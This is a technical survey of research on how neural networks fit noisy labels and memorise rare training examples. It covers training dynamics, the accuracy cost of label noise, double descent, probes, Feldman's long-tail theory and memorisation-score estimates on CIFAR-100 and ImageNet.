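Feng and Tu (2021), in *Phases of learning dynamics in artificial neural networks*, trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons on 4,000 MNIST digits, some with random labels. They tracked the errors on correctly and wrongly labelled digits separately and found four phases of training.

| Epochs | Error on correct labels | Error on wrong labels | Test error |
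|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | falls quickly | rises slightly | falls quickly |
| 10–70 | flat | flat | low and flat |
| 70–200 | falls to zero | falls to zero | rises quickly |
| after 200 | zero | zero | high and flat |

The reported results on CIFAR-10 are similar. The network's error against the wrong labels rises at first because it is learning the true classes of the mislabelled pictures.

During the long flat stretch, the correct and wrong labels are still pushing the network in opposite directions. If the airplane labels now have 10% symmetric noise and the network gives "airplane" a probability of 90%, each of the 90 correct labels pushes the airplane logit up by 0.1, and each of the 10 wrong ones pushes it down by 0.9. Each group's pushes add up to 9 units, so they cancel.

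Maini and colleagues found that the 10% of examples with wrong labels contributed as much to the gradient in their ResNet-9 as all the others together. The cosine similarity between the two groups' average gradients, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions, stayed below −0.75 in every layer for most of the period in which the network fitted the wrong labels. They take this as a sign that fitting wrong labels harms the learning of correct ones. That inference seems weak, because the two groups must have nearly opposite gradients whenever the total gradient is close to zero, whatever happens to test accuracy.

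To reduce the loss further, the network has to use features that distinguish one airplane from the next, such as a particular background. Bathula and Joshi measured this change. They collected the last-layer gradients of all training examples, subtracted the average, and worked out what share $q_k$ of the remaining variation lies along each independent direction $k$. The effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k \log q_k\Big)$$

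The effective rank is 10 if the variation spreads evenly over ten directions. It rose while the networks were fitting wrong labels and collapsed once they had fitted them. It peaked at about 29 for clean training and 97 with 60% of the labels corrupted.

Bathula and Joshi then asked which examples raised the effective rank most. At the peak, between 69% and 96% of the top 100 examples had wrong labels, depending on the network and dataset. These tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise, on a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. On CIFAR-10N, where the wrong labels are human errors, 94% of the top 100 were mislabelled. In several settings the effective rank started to rise before test accuracy fell, although they identified the start of the rise only in hindsight.

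Feng and Tu found that test error reaches its minimum at about the same point in training whatever the noise rate, but networks take longer to fit all the labels as the noise rate rises. The losses of correctly and wrongly labelled examples differed most during the flat stretch of training, so small-loss selection works best then.

### What fitting wrong labels costs in test accuracy

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained eight combinations of network and dataset at several noise rates, until training accuracy reached 99% or for 500 epochs. They drew the random labels from all classes, so noise settings of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% make 18%, 36%, 54% and 72% of the labels wrong on a ten-class dataset. Test accuracy for four of the combinations, averaged over three runs, is below. Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of small greyscale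 pictures of clothing, and CNN means convolutional network.

| Network and dataset | No wrong labels | 18% wrong | 36% wrong | 54% wrong | 72% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 97.9% | 87.4% | 73.3% | 54.2% | 32.1% |
| CNN, Fashion-MNIST | 90.7% | 77.7% | 61.4% | 43.3% | 25.6% |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 75.0% | 60.5% | 46.2% | 31.0% | 18.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 67.4% | 51.5% | 34.5% | 20.0% |

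Multiplying the accuracy without noise by the share of correct labels roughly predicts most of the accuracies in this table. For the ResNet-18 with 36% wrong labels, this gives 80.0% × 0.64 = 51.2%, and the measured accuracy is 51.5%. The estimate is within four points for every entry in the last three rows. We would expect this if the network gave each new picture the label of a similar training picture, because a wrong training label would then cause a wrong prediction. On MNIST, the networks did better than the estimate, by up to 11 points. An AlexNet on CIFAR-100 with high noise did up to 5 points worse.

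Ketha and Ramaswamy trained their networks without dropout or other common safeguards, which made them unusually vulnerable to wrong labels. Wei and colleagues' networks did far better on CIFAR-10N with 40% of labels wrong through human error, so the training recipe can matter as much as the noise rate.

Most of the drop in test accuracy comes from fitting the wrong labels rather than from merely having them in the training set. When Ketha and Ramaswamy stopped training at the epoch with the best test accuracy, their MNIST network still scored more than 90% on the test set, even at their 80% noise setting. Similarly, Feng and Tu found that the final test error rose almost linearly with the noise rate, whereas the lowest test error during training hardly changed at first, then rose sharply and met the final error at a noise rate of about 85%.

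Networks can still generalise at much higher noise rates if there are enough correct labels. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added 100 randomly labelled examples for every clean one in MNIST and still got more than 90% test accuracy. If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, the correct label appears only 11 times for every 10 times each wrong one does. But they kept all the clean examples when they added the noisy ones, and they found that a higher ratio of random to clean labels requires a larger dataset.

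### Larger networks and harmless overfitting

Larger networks can fit more wrong labels, but they are harmed more by them only up to a certain size. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) described how test error first falls as networks grow, then rises, and then falls again. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can just fit its whole training set, and label noise makes the peak much higher.

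Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, reproduced the curve with one-hidden-layer networks on 4,000 MNIST digits and four-stage convolutional networks on all of CIFAR-10. More noise raised the peak on both datasets. With no added noise, the MNIST peak nearly vanished, and Umar and colleagues suggest that the small remainder comes from errors in MNIST's own labels.

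In a common explanation, a network too small to fit the wrong labels can learn only the shared patterns. A network at the threshold is just large enough to fit every label, but only with a few extreme settings of its weights, and these distort its predictions on other pictures. A much larger network can fit the same labels in many ways, and gradient descent tends to find one that distorts those predictions less. Liu and Lu saw the second fall in test error on modular arithmetic with several optimisers and noise rates. Stronger weight decay moved the threshold to larger networks, because the penalty reduces how much a network of a given size can fit.

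The second fall does not necessarily remove all the harm from noise. In Umar and colleagues' largest networks, test error stayed above zero at every noise level and was higher with more noise. For linear models, which are simpler, *Benign overfitting in linear regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2020) gave conditions under which a model fits noisy data exactly and still predicts almost as well as possible. Roughly, the model needs a few important input directions that carry the real pattern and a great many unimportant ones. It can then fit each noisy label by making tiny adjustments along the unimportant directions. A new example shares almost none of the training examples' exact values in those directions, so the adjustments barely affect its prediction.

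Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) argue in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* that overfitting in deep networks is usually not benign. They call overfitting benign if its harm vanishes as the data grow, catastrophic if the model becomes useless, and tempered if modest noise does lasting but limited harm. The near-proportional losses in Ketha and Ramaswamy's table are consistent with tempered overfitting, but the table covers only one dataset size, so we can't tell from it what happens as the data grow.

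### Layers and neurons

If a network stored its wrong labels in one place, people could remove them after training. Several researchers thought it stored them in the last few layers. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) found that a network's internal representations of mislabelled images match the given label only in the final layers. Stephenson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the geometry of each layer's outputs and proposed regularising the final layer.

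Maini and colleagues tested the idea by changing the layers directly. In their first experiment they took a trained network and reset one layer at a time to its weights from an earlier epoch. Resetting the final layers hardly changed the network's accuracy on the wrong labels, even when the weights came from before epoch 30, when it had fitted few of those labels. The layers that did matter differed between a ResNet-9, a ResNet-50 and a small Vision Transformer, and were largely the same ones that mattered for correct labels.

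The second experiment is more convincing. They reset one layer of the ResNet-9 to its random starting weights, froze all the others and retrained that layer on correctly labelled examples only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again predicted nearly 100% of the wrong labels, although the retrained layer had never seen them. The other layers must therefore contain enough information to produce each wrong label. When a retrained layer fails to recover the wrong labels, this doesn't show that the other layers lack that information, because the retrained layer may have found a different solution. For example, one MNIST layer passed 70% accuracy on the wrong labels during retraining but ended below 10%.

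The difference was clearer at the level of single neurons. For 1,000 correctly labelled and 1,000 mislabelled pictures, the most important neurons or channels were switched off one by one until the prediction changed. This took an average of 5.1 neurons or channels for mislabelled pictures and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. These neurons were scattered over many layers. Using the count to find wrong labels gave an AUC of 0.89, slightly better than using learning time.

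They then built a network that keeps its memorisation in chosen neurons, using a method they call example-tied dropout. Some neurons in each layer are always active. Each training picture also has a small set of its own neurons, which are active only when that picture is in the batch. After training, they switched off all the picture-specific neurons. The ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with 10% noise changed as follows:

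| Accuracy on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in the training set | 99.3% | 3.1% |
| Correct labels in the training set | 99.9% | 90.8% |
| Test pictures | 79.3% | 82.7% |

The network thus lost about a tenth of its correct training predictions along with the wrong ones. Most of the affected pictures were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in CIFAR-10 itself. The same neurons apparently store both wrong labels and atypical examples, so removing them cannot erase one without the other. Removing them still raised test accuracy on this dataset by 3.4 points.

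Networks trained on correct labels also keep information about individual pictures. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every ImageNet training picture a second, randomly chosen label. They trained a Vision Transformer on the true labels and trained one extra layer, which did not influence the rest of the network, to predict the random labels from the network's internal representation. By the end of training, the extra layer correctly predicted about 70% of the random labels.

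An extra layer trained on top of the frozen, untrained network could not fit the random labels, so the ability to fit them came from training the network. This ability also grew with depth, from nearly 0% after the first of the 12 blocks to high values in the later ones. These results are compatible with those of Maini and colleagues, because all the earlier layers help make a picture's identity easy to read in a deep layer, and the weights responsible may still lie anywhere in the network.

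Becker and colleagues next penalised the network whenever the extra layer predicted the random labels correctly. On ImageNet, test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, the same penalty on a different network reduced random-label accuracy to chance but did not improve test accuracy. Information about individual pictures is therefore not always harmful, even when the network does not need it.

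The disagreement over which layers are most involved in memorisation extends beyond images. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024), which tests 12 language classification tasks, suggests that different experiments and definitions of memorisation may explain the disagreement.

### Correct answers inside networks that fitted wrong labels

A network that has fitted wrong labels may still represent new pictures well in its internal layers and make errors only when it turns those representations into predictions. Ketha and Ramaswamy tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that works on the outputs of one layer. They built it using only the noisy labels that the network trained on. For each class, they collected the layer's outputs for all training pictures with that label and found the set of directions that captures 99% of the variation in those outputs. The probe assigns a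 new picture to the class whose set of directions makes the smallest angle with the layer's output for that picture.

The best layer's test accuracy compares with the network's own as follows (network first, probe second):

| Network and dataset | 18% wrong | 36% wrong | 54% wrong | 72% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 87.4 / 96.9 | 73.3 / 96.5 | 54.2 / 94.8 | 32.1 / 83.4 |
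| CNN, Fashion-MNIST | 77.7 / 83.6 | 61.4 / 81.9 | 43.3 / 80.0 | 25.6 / 73.9 |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 60.5 / 61.9 | 46.2 / 49.0 | 31.0 / 39.3 | 18.3 / 29.3 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 67.4 / 67.1 | 51.5 / 62.0 | 34.5 / 57.7 | 20.0 / 43.9 |

When 72% of its training labels are wrong, the MNIST network classifies a third of the test digits correctly, while the probe classifies more than four fifths correctly. In the later layers of many networks, the same probe also reproduces nearly all the noisy training labels. The network has apparently moved each mislabelled training image close to its wrong class, but it still places most new images near the right one. This would explain why Maini and colleagues could retrain a last layer on clean examples and still recover the wrong labels.

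It is less clear how much of the gain comes from what the network learned. A probe that describes a class by thousands of pictures averages out scattered wrong labels, which would help with almost any features. As a control, Ketha and Ramaswamy applied the probe to networks with random, untrained weights, and at noise settings above 20% it still beat the trained networks' own predictions. Probes on trained networks usually did even better in at least one layer, though not always at the highest noise levels. Other simple classifiers, such as picking the class with the nearest average, worked about as well as their probe.

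A probe that classifies new pictures well is often much worse at recovering the true labels of mislabelled training pictures. Ketha and Ramaswamy used the best probe to relabel the training set. At the 20% setting, it corrected 94% of the wrong labels for a CNN on MNIST but only 0.15% for an AlexNet on CIFAR-100, even though that probe outperformed the AlexNet on test pictures by almost 10 points. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it corrected 6% of the wrong labels and made 24% of the correct ones wrong.

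In a follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) applied the probe throughout training. In most networks, the probe's test accuracy rose together with the network's own and peaked early, then fell much less than the network's. They also built a simpler, linear probe with one direction per class. Because it is linear, its directions can directly replace the weights of the network's last layer. In the later part of training, this replacement usually raised the network's test accuracy without further training. When they made the replacement at epoch 40 and then resumed training on the noisy labels, much of the gain usually wore off.

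The ResNet-18, the most modern network tested, was the main exception. Probes on its later layers were no more accurate than the network itself, so replacing the last layer's weights did not help, and it lowered accuracy at low noise rates. The best probe results came from two early layers with 16,384 outputs each. In the first of these, the probe was about as accurate before the network was trained as after, so the ResNet-18 figures in the table probably reflect the probe more than anything the network learned.

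Umar and colleagues compared the layers of different networks directly, without probes. For each test picture, they found its nearest neighbour according to one network's layer and checked how near that neighbour was according to another's. By this measure, the hidden layers of very large networks were almost equally informative whether the training labels were clean or moderately noisy. The logits differed more between networks as the noise increased, so the damage shows mainly at the last step, as it does in Ketha and Ramaswamy's simpler networks. Training on completely random labels also damaged the hidden layers, making them less informative than random, untrained features.

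Liu and Lu give the clearest example of recovering a true rule from networks that have also fitted wrong labels. When a two-layer network learns modular addition from clean data, each neuron's weights form a wave over the numbers 0 to 112. Liu and Lu took networks that had fitted random answers to 80% of their training sums, kept only the strongest wave in each neuron, and deleted the rest. The remaining network answered nearly all the test sums correctly, and the deleted part held most of the wrong answers. The method relied on knowing what the correct solution looks like. A more general method, which sorts whole neurons into useful and memorising ones without that knowledge, improved test accuracy by less. Liu and Lu attribute the smaller gain to the correct rule being spread across the same neurons as the wrong answers.

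## Why fitting rare examples can lower test error, and when it raises it

When Maini and colleagues removed the wrong labels that their network had memorised, the network also lost some correct predictions for unusual pictures. With 10% of the labels wrong, the benefit outweighed this loss. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that on cleaner data it often would not, because a learner has to memorise individual examples to get close to the lowest possible test error when a dataset contains many rare kinds of picture.

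### Groups with a single training example

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, or groups of similar pictures. The bird class, for example, contains pictures of many species, taken close up, in foliage or in the sky. A few groups are common and many are rare, which is called a long-tailed distribution.

In a training set drawn from such a mixture, many groups appear exactly once, in examples Feldman calls singletons. Suppose a training set has one picture of a penguin underwater, labelled "bird", and a network trained without it would call it a fish. A network that does not fit the label will probably call later underwater penguins fish too, while one that fits it and treats similar pictures alike will get them right. Fitting the label then lowers test error by the share of new pictures that show underwater penguins.

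To make this precise, Feldman first treats each group as a single point with one true label. The group's frequency $\alpha$, its share of all pictures, comes at random from a fixed list, and the learner does not know which group got which frequency. For any learner $A$ with $n$ training examples,

$$\text{err}(A) \ge \text{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of singletons } A \text{ does not fit}]$$

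Here $\text{err}(A)$ is the expected test error, $\mathbb{E}$ means the average, and $\text{opt}$ is the lowest expected error that any learner can reach. It is above zero because the learner has to guess the labels of groups it has never seen. The coefficient is

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

The chance that a group with frequency $\alpha$ appears exactly once in $n$ draws is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of the groups that appear once. Getting such a group wrong lowers test accuracy by $\tau_1$ on average. The full theorem adds similar terms for groups that appear twice, three times and so on.

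Feldman calculates $\tau_1$ for Zipf's law, under which the $i$-th most common group has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 groups and 50,000 training examples, $\tau_1$ is about 0.47/50,000. A learner that fails to fit 1,000 singletons has a test error at least 1,000 × 0.47/50,000 = 0.94 percentage points above the minimum. About 17% of the training set, or 8,500 examples, are singletons. A learner that ignored them all and guessed among ten classes would get 90% of them wrong, which adds about 7 percentage points to a minimum error of about 15%.

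### The memorisation score

A network can fit an example without memorising it, because similar examples may be enough to predict its label. Feldman's memorisation score separates the two:

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

A training example's memorisation score is the probability that a network trained with it classifies it correctly, minus the same probability for a network trained without it. These are probabilities because the trained network varies with its random starting weights. If 95% of networks trained with a penguin photo call it a bird and only 15% of those trained without it do, its score is 0.80. A sparrow photo that nearly every network gets right either way scores about zero. Apart from a negligible correction, the expected average score across the training set equals the expected generalisation gap, so if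 networks average 100% training accuracy and 94% test accuracy, the average score is about 0.06. Exact scores require retraining without each example, so researchers estimate them for real datasets.

If the rest of the data gives no clue to a singleton's label, a learner can fit it only by memorising it, and a cap on the score raises test error. Feldman calculates the effect of a cap of 0.5 in a ten-class problem with Zipf frequencies and no wrong labels:

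| Groups | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Extra error from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

The cap raises test error more when each group has fewer examples, so it can hurt a small minority within a dataset more than the majority.

Differentially private training gives some practical evidence that memorisation can lower test error. It limits how much any one example can change the result, so it also limits memorisation. Feldman reports that Papernot and colleagues got 98% accuracy on MNIST with privacy and 99.2% without. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, they got 82.7% with privacy and 92.8% without. Feldman accepts that better private methods may close part of the gap.

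Arpit and colleagues seem to have found that limiting memorisation does little harm to accuracy, since some of their regularisation methods made networks much worse at fitting random labels without much harm to their accuracy on true ones. Feldman points out that nearly all of these networks still fitted the true training labels almost perfectly, while their test accuracy was at most 78%, so they were still memorising a lot.

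### Useful singletons and useless ones

Some singletons come from groups so rare that the learner will almost never see another member. Feldman's central claim is that one example is not enough for a learner to tell these outliers from useful singletons.

He illustrates it with 50,000 training examples drawn from two kinds of group. Half of all pictures come from 25,000 groups, each with a frequency of 1 in 50,000, and the other half come from 1.25 billion groups, each with a frequency of 1 in 2.5 billion. The training set will contain about 9,200 singletons from the more common groups and 25,000 from the very rare ones. In a two-class problem, fitting the 9,200 instead of guessing lowers test error by about 9 points, while fitting the 25,000 barely changes it. But a learner that is given only the examples can't tell the two kinds of singleton apart, so it has to fit all 34,200 to be sure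 of the 9 points.

The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. Feldman defines a margin as the probability that the given label is right minus the probability of the most likely alternative. If the margin is positive, failing to fit a singleton raises test error by $\tau_1$ times the margin on average. So a near-optimal learner also fits a mislabelled singleton if the given label is the best guess from all its other information. It will be wrong about that group, but fitting singletons in this way lowers the average error over all of them.

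This argument does not justify fitting every wrong label. If an ordinary picture of an airplane is labelled "frog", thousands of similar airplanes show that the label is wrong, and Feldman says that memorising it is unnecessary and can be harmful. Symmetric noise mostly affects pictures like this, so the large losses that Ketha and Ramaswamy measured do not contradict the theorem.

Li and colleagues criticise Feldman's theory for failing to separate atypical examples from noise. The criticism is accurate, but the learner in Feldman's model has no information that would distinguish them. A second annotator's label, or anything in the image that shows how common its group is, would weaken the claim, and several methods for telling hard examples from mislabelled ones look for such evidence.

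### When the assumptions fail

The theorem for clean labels needs changes when labels are noisy. If 40% of labels are replaced by random draws from all the classes, the margin is 0.6, and the expected error added by not fitting a singleton in the Zipf example falls from 0.47/50,000 to 0.28/50,000. Not fitting it still adds error when 80% of labels are replaced, because the given label is still the best guess. Systematic labelling errors can reverse the result. If most pictures labelled "horned viper" show sidewinders, a singleton with that label is probably mislabelled, and fitting it raises the expected error.

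High noise does more damage in groups with many examples, where fitting each label is worse than a majority vote. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, gives a clear case. The label depends on one input with eight possible values, and 16 other inputs are irrelevant. Depending on the value, 10% or 20% of the labels are wrong. With 4,096 training examples, each value has about 500, so nothing is rare. Five learners fitted almost every training label, but their test errors differed greatly:

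| Learner | Test error above the minimum |
|---|---|
| Lookup table plus majority vote | 0.1 points |
| Random forest | 0.5 points |
| Gradient boosting | 6.4 points |
| Nearest neighbour | 12.5 points |
| Full-depth decision tree | 13.1 points |

The lookup table returns a stored label only for an input identical to a training example. For any other input, it takes a vote among the training examples with the same informative value, so a single wrong label has little effect. If a value had only one training example, that example would decide the vote, as Feldman's argument requires. But the table works only because Nikolaou built in which part of the input is informative, and an image classifier has to learn that from the same noisy data.

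When label noise is very small, fitting the training data closely can lower test error even without rare groups. Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022), in *Memorize to Generalize*, studied linear regression with more weights than examples. As the variance $\sigma^2$ of the label noise shrinks, any method whose training error is at least a certain constant times $\sigma^4$ has a higher test error than necessary. If $\sigma^2$ is 0.01, $\sigma^4$ is 0.0001, so the best model's training error is far below the noise variance.

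Feldman's argument also assumes that fitting one picture changes predictions for the rest of its group, which he calls coupling. The weaker the coupling, the less test error rises when a learner fails to fit its training examples, and without coupling it does not rise at all. A nearest-neighbour rule has full coupling when the groups are well separated, and Feldman proves strong coupling for linear classifiers with very many inputs. For deep networks he argues only that strong coupling is likely. His proof also assumes that groups do not overlap, which leaves out ambiguous pictures, although he expects the basic argument to still hold for them.

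Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, prove when memorising rare examples lowers test error in a small network. Each of their examples has one patch with a feature shared by its class and one patch of individual detail. Memorising the detail helps with unusual examples if details correlate much more strongly within a class than between classes, after allowing for class sizes. If both this correlation and the shared feature are weak, test error stays above a fixed level. Their error bound for a class's unusual examples also gets worse as other classes grow, because the network's memory of the larger classes' details dominates.

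The learner in Feldman's theorem is given the plausibility of each possible labelling. If this information is wrong, the learner may choose the wrong labels to fit. It doesn't need the group frequencies, but fitting singletons helps noticeably only if some of those frequencies are near $1/n$. Feldman proves that ignoring singletons barely raises test error if every group is either common enough to appear many times or far too rare to matter.

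Experiments by Becker and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. Their penalty on memorisation helped on the full ImageNet but not on CIFAR-100 or small subsets of ImageNet. On ImageNet-LT, a version in which many classes have few pictures, the penalty left the network unable to predict the small classes correctly. When they added wrong labels to ImageNet, the penalty gave substantial gains.

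### New combinations of rare features

In Feldman's account, memorising a picture helps only with similar pictures. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) showed that memorised features can also help with combinations of features that never occurred in training.

In their linear model, each example has a few active features out of a very large number. The $i$-th most common feature appears with probability proportional to $i^{-a}$, so a larger $a$ means a thinner tail. The label is a weighted sum of the active features. There are more features than examples, and the learner picks the solution with the smallest weights among those that fit best.

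Many training examples contain only common features, and these examples determine the weights of those features. An example that also has one rare feature then determines that feature's weight by subtraction. If the common features contribute 5 and the label is 9, the rare feature contributes 4. If another example shows that a second rare feature contributes 1, the model can predict the label of an example that contains both rare features, although no training example does.

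Without label noise, the result holds for $a > 1$ and covers almost all the features that appear in training. With noise, the proof needs $a > 2$, so that an example almost never has two rare features. Each rare feature seen only once then adds an error of about the noise variance, up to a logarithmic factor. The error in that one label thus affects every combination that uses the feature.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the idea on neural networks, which had to add up the values of three images. Most of the images were MNIST digits, but ten were handwritten characters from another dataset, Omniglot. Each character had a value from 0 to 9 and appeared once in training. Every test example contained two of these characters. Three of the networks processed each image separately before combining the results, while the fourth mixed the images from its first layer. The figures are test losses:

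| Network | No weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Separate images, outputs added | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separate images, one combining layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Separate images, two combining layers | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Images mixed from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Weight decay raised the training loss only slightly, to between 0.02 and 0.05, but multiplied the test loss of the first three networks by about 5 to 16. The mixing network failed with or without weight decay, so memorising is not enough without a suitable architecture. The test reused the training character images, so it measured how well the networks combined memorised items, not whether they recognised new drawings of the characters. Strong weight decay also limits more than memorisation. In a related experiment with rare nines, the test digits were new images, and the networks that processed images separately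 still did well.

### When a misleading cue explains most examples

Memorisation can also stop a network from learning a feature it needs. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of telling cows from camels when most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The background is a spurious cue, one that predicts the label in training but not in later use.

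Their model has a feature for the animal, a stronger one for the background, and random details unique to each picture. Suppose 900 of 1,000 training animals stand on their usual background. The network learns the background first because it is the stronger signal. If the pictures have no unique details, the 100 exceptions keep a high loss. The network can reduce that loss only by using the animal, so it ends up classifying new pictures correctly.

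When each of the 100 exceptions has unique details, the network can use them to fit the exceptions one by one. As the loss on these examples approaches zero, so do their gradients, and the network gets little training signal for recognising the animal. It has perfect training accuracy but classifies new pictures by background. If cows and camels are equally likely on either background at test time, its accuracy is about 50%, and it misclassifies every new exception.

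Bayat and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier with very weak weight decay, as the number of examples grows. Their proof requires the background to match the label in more than 50.1% of training pictures and to be strong enough for the classifier to learn it first. Each picture's unique details must also have enough dimensions that they barely overlap with those of other pictures. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) gives some evidence from deep networks, reporting that a small share of neurons accounts for high training accuracy on such exceptions, while test accuracy on them stays poor.

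The cow example does not contradict Feldman. In his model, a learner cannot work out the label of a useful singleton from the other examples, and fitting it helps with the rest of its group. In the cow example, the animal determines the right label for every picture, and the memorised details are random, so they don't help with other pictures. Feldman also assumes that test pictures come from the same mixture as training pictures. If 90% of the test animals stood on their usual background, the faulty classifier would score about 90%, and its failure would be easy to miss.

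Their remedy, memorisation-aware training (MAT), uses predictions from networks that have not seen the example. Two networks each train on a random half of the data and predict the labels of the other half. MAT converts these predictions into calibrated probabilities $\bar p$, which reflect how often each class really occurs when the networks make a given prediction. It adds their logarithms to the main network's logits $f(x)$ during training:

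$$\text{loss} = -\log\Big[\text{softmax}\big(f(x) + \log \bar p(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]_y$$

Suppose the calibrated probabilities for a cow on sand are 10% cow and 90% camel. If the main network's own logits are equal, the loss is $-\log 0.1 = 2.3$. For a cow on grass, where the probability of cow is 90%, the loss is 0.11. The added term already contains what the background predicts, so the main network gains little by learning the background again. The animal becomes the strongest remaining pattern, and learning it lowers the loss on all the exceptions, such as cows on sand, together.

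Bayat and colleagues tested MAT on Waterbirds, which shows land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds, and on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the spurious cue. The worst group is the combination of class and cue with the lowest test accuracy.

| Dataset | Standard training, average | Standard training, worst group | MAT, average | MAT, worst group |
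|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 72.6% | 90.4% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 95.6% | 47.2% | 92.4% | 90.5% |

These runs used group labels only to choose between trained models. Worst-group accuracy improved greatly, but average accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points. Two other methods scored slightly higher than MAT on the worst group of Waterbirds, at about 90%.

MAT depends on the exceptions having correct labels. An airplane labelled "frog" also gets held-out predictions that contradict its label. If its calibrated probability for "frog" is 1%, its loss starts at 4.6, twice that of the cow on sand, so training pushes the network even harder to fit the wrong label.

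## Measuring what networks memorise on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Feldman's theorem is about an abstract mixture of groups, and nobody knows how common each group is in a real dataset. But the theory predicts that networks should memorise many of the rarer training pictures, and that each of those pictures should improve accuracy on a few similar test pictures. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested both predictions on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. This required estimating the memorisation score of every training picture.

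### Estimating scores from random subsets

Measuring the scores directly would mean retraining many networks without each picture in turn. A precision of 0.1 requires roughly 100 networks per picture, or 5 million networks for the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-100. Feldman and Zhang took about four hours to train one ResNet-50, so training them all on a single graphics processor would take more than 2,000 years.

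Their estimator leaves out many pictures at once:

1. Draw a random 70% of the training set.
2. Train a network on it.
3. Repeat with a new random subset each time, 4,000 times for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 times for ImageNet.
4. For each training picture, find the share of networks that predict its given label among those that trained on it, and subtract the same share among those that did not.

About 2,800 of the 4,000 subsets contain the underwater penguin picture and 1,200 do not. If 2,660 of the 2,800 networks trained with it classify it as a bird (95%), and 240 of the 1,200 trained without it do (20%), the picture's score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. Each network also lacks about 15,000 other pictures, but these vary at random between the two groups, so their effects average out.

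This method saves computation because every network contributes to the score of every picture. The same networks also give the influence of each training picture on each test picture, using the same calculation but counting correct predictions on the test picture instead of the training picture.

Feldman and Zhang prove a limit on the error. With $t$ networks, and $p$ the smaller of the shares that include and exclude a given picture (here 0.3), the expected squared error is at most

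$$\frac{1}{pt} + \frac{1}{(1-p)t} + \frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2}$$

For 4,000 networks this is 1/1,200 + 1/2,800 plus a negligible third term, or about 0.0012, so the standard deviation is at most the square root of that, 0.035. For ImageNet's 2,000 networks the limit is 0.049. These limits are conservative, since the usual formula for the error of a proportion gives only about 0.012 for the penguin.

The estimates differ slightly from the original score because they describe networks trained on 70% of the data. On CIFAR-100 these networks reached 72.3% test accuracy, compared with about 76% for networks trained on all the data. Since the average score roughly equals the generalisation gap, the estimates are probably about 0.04 too high on average. Training on a larger subset would reduce this bias but leave fewer networks that had not seen each picture.

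### What happens when the memorised pictures are gone

Images with memorisation scores near 0 look typical of their class, while those near 1 are atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled. About 32% of ImageNet's training images score at least 0.3, and 18,099 of CIFAR-100's (36%) score at least 0.25. MNIST has far fewer high-scoring images, as expected, since it has little variety and thousands of examples per class.

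Removing the memorised 32% of ImageNet's training images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of randomly chosen images lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised images were therefore more useful than average, probably because most randomly chosen images are easy ones that the network doesn't need. But the difference was only about 0.8 points, even though some 400,000 images were removed each time.

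That figure is a net effect, because the removed group includes mislabelled images and removing those should raise accuracy. The atypical images in the group therefore probably help more than the comparison suggests. By contrast, accuracy rose when Beyer and colleagues discarded 10% of the training images with their filter, which works much like choosing by memorisation score. They removed a smaller share and used a stronger classifier, so mislabelled images probably made up more of what they removed.

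The second prediction, that individual training pictures help the network classify particular test pictures, is more specific to Feldman's theory. Feldman and Zhang tested it by looking for pairs of one training picture and one test picture from the same class, where the training picture had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test picture.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
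|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test pictures in them | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
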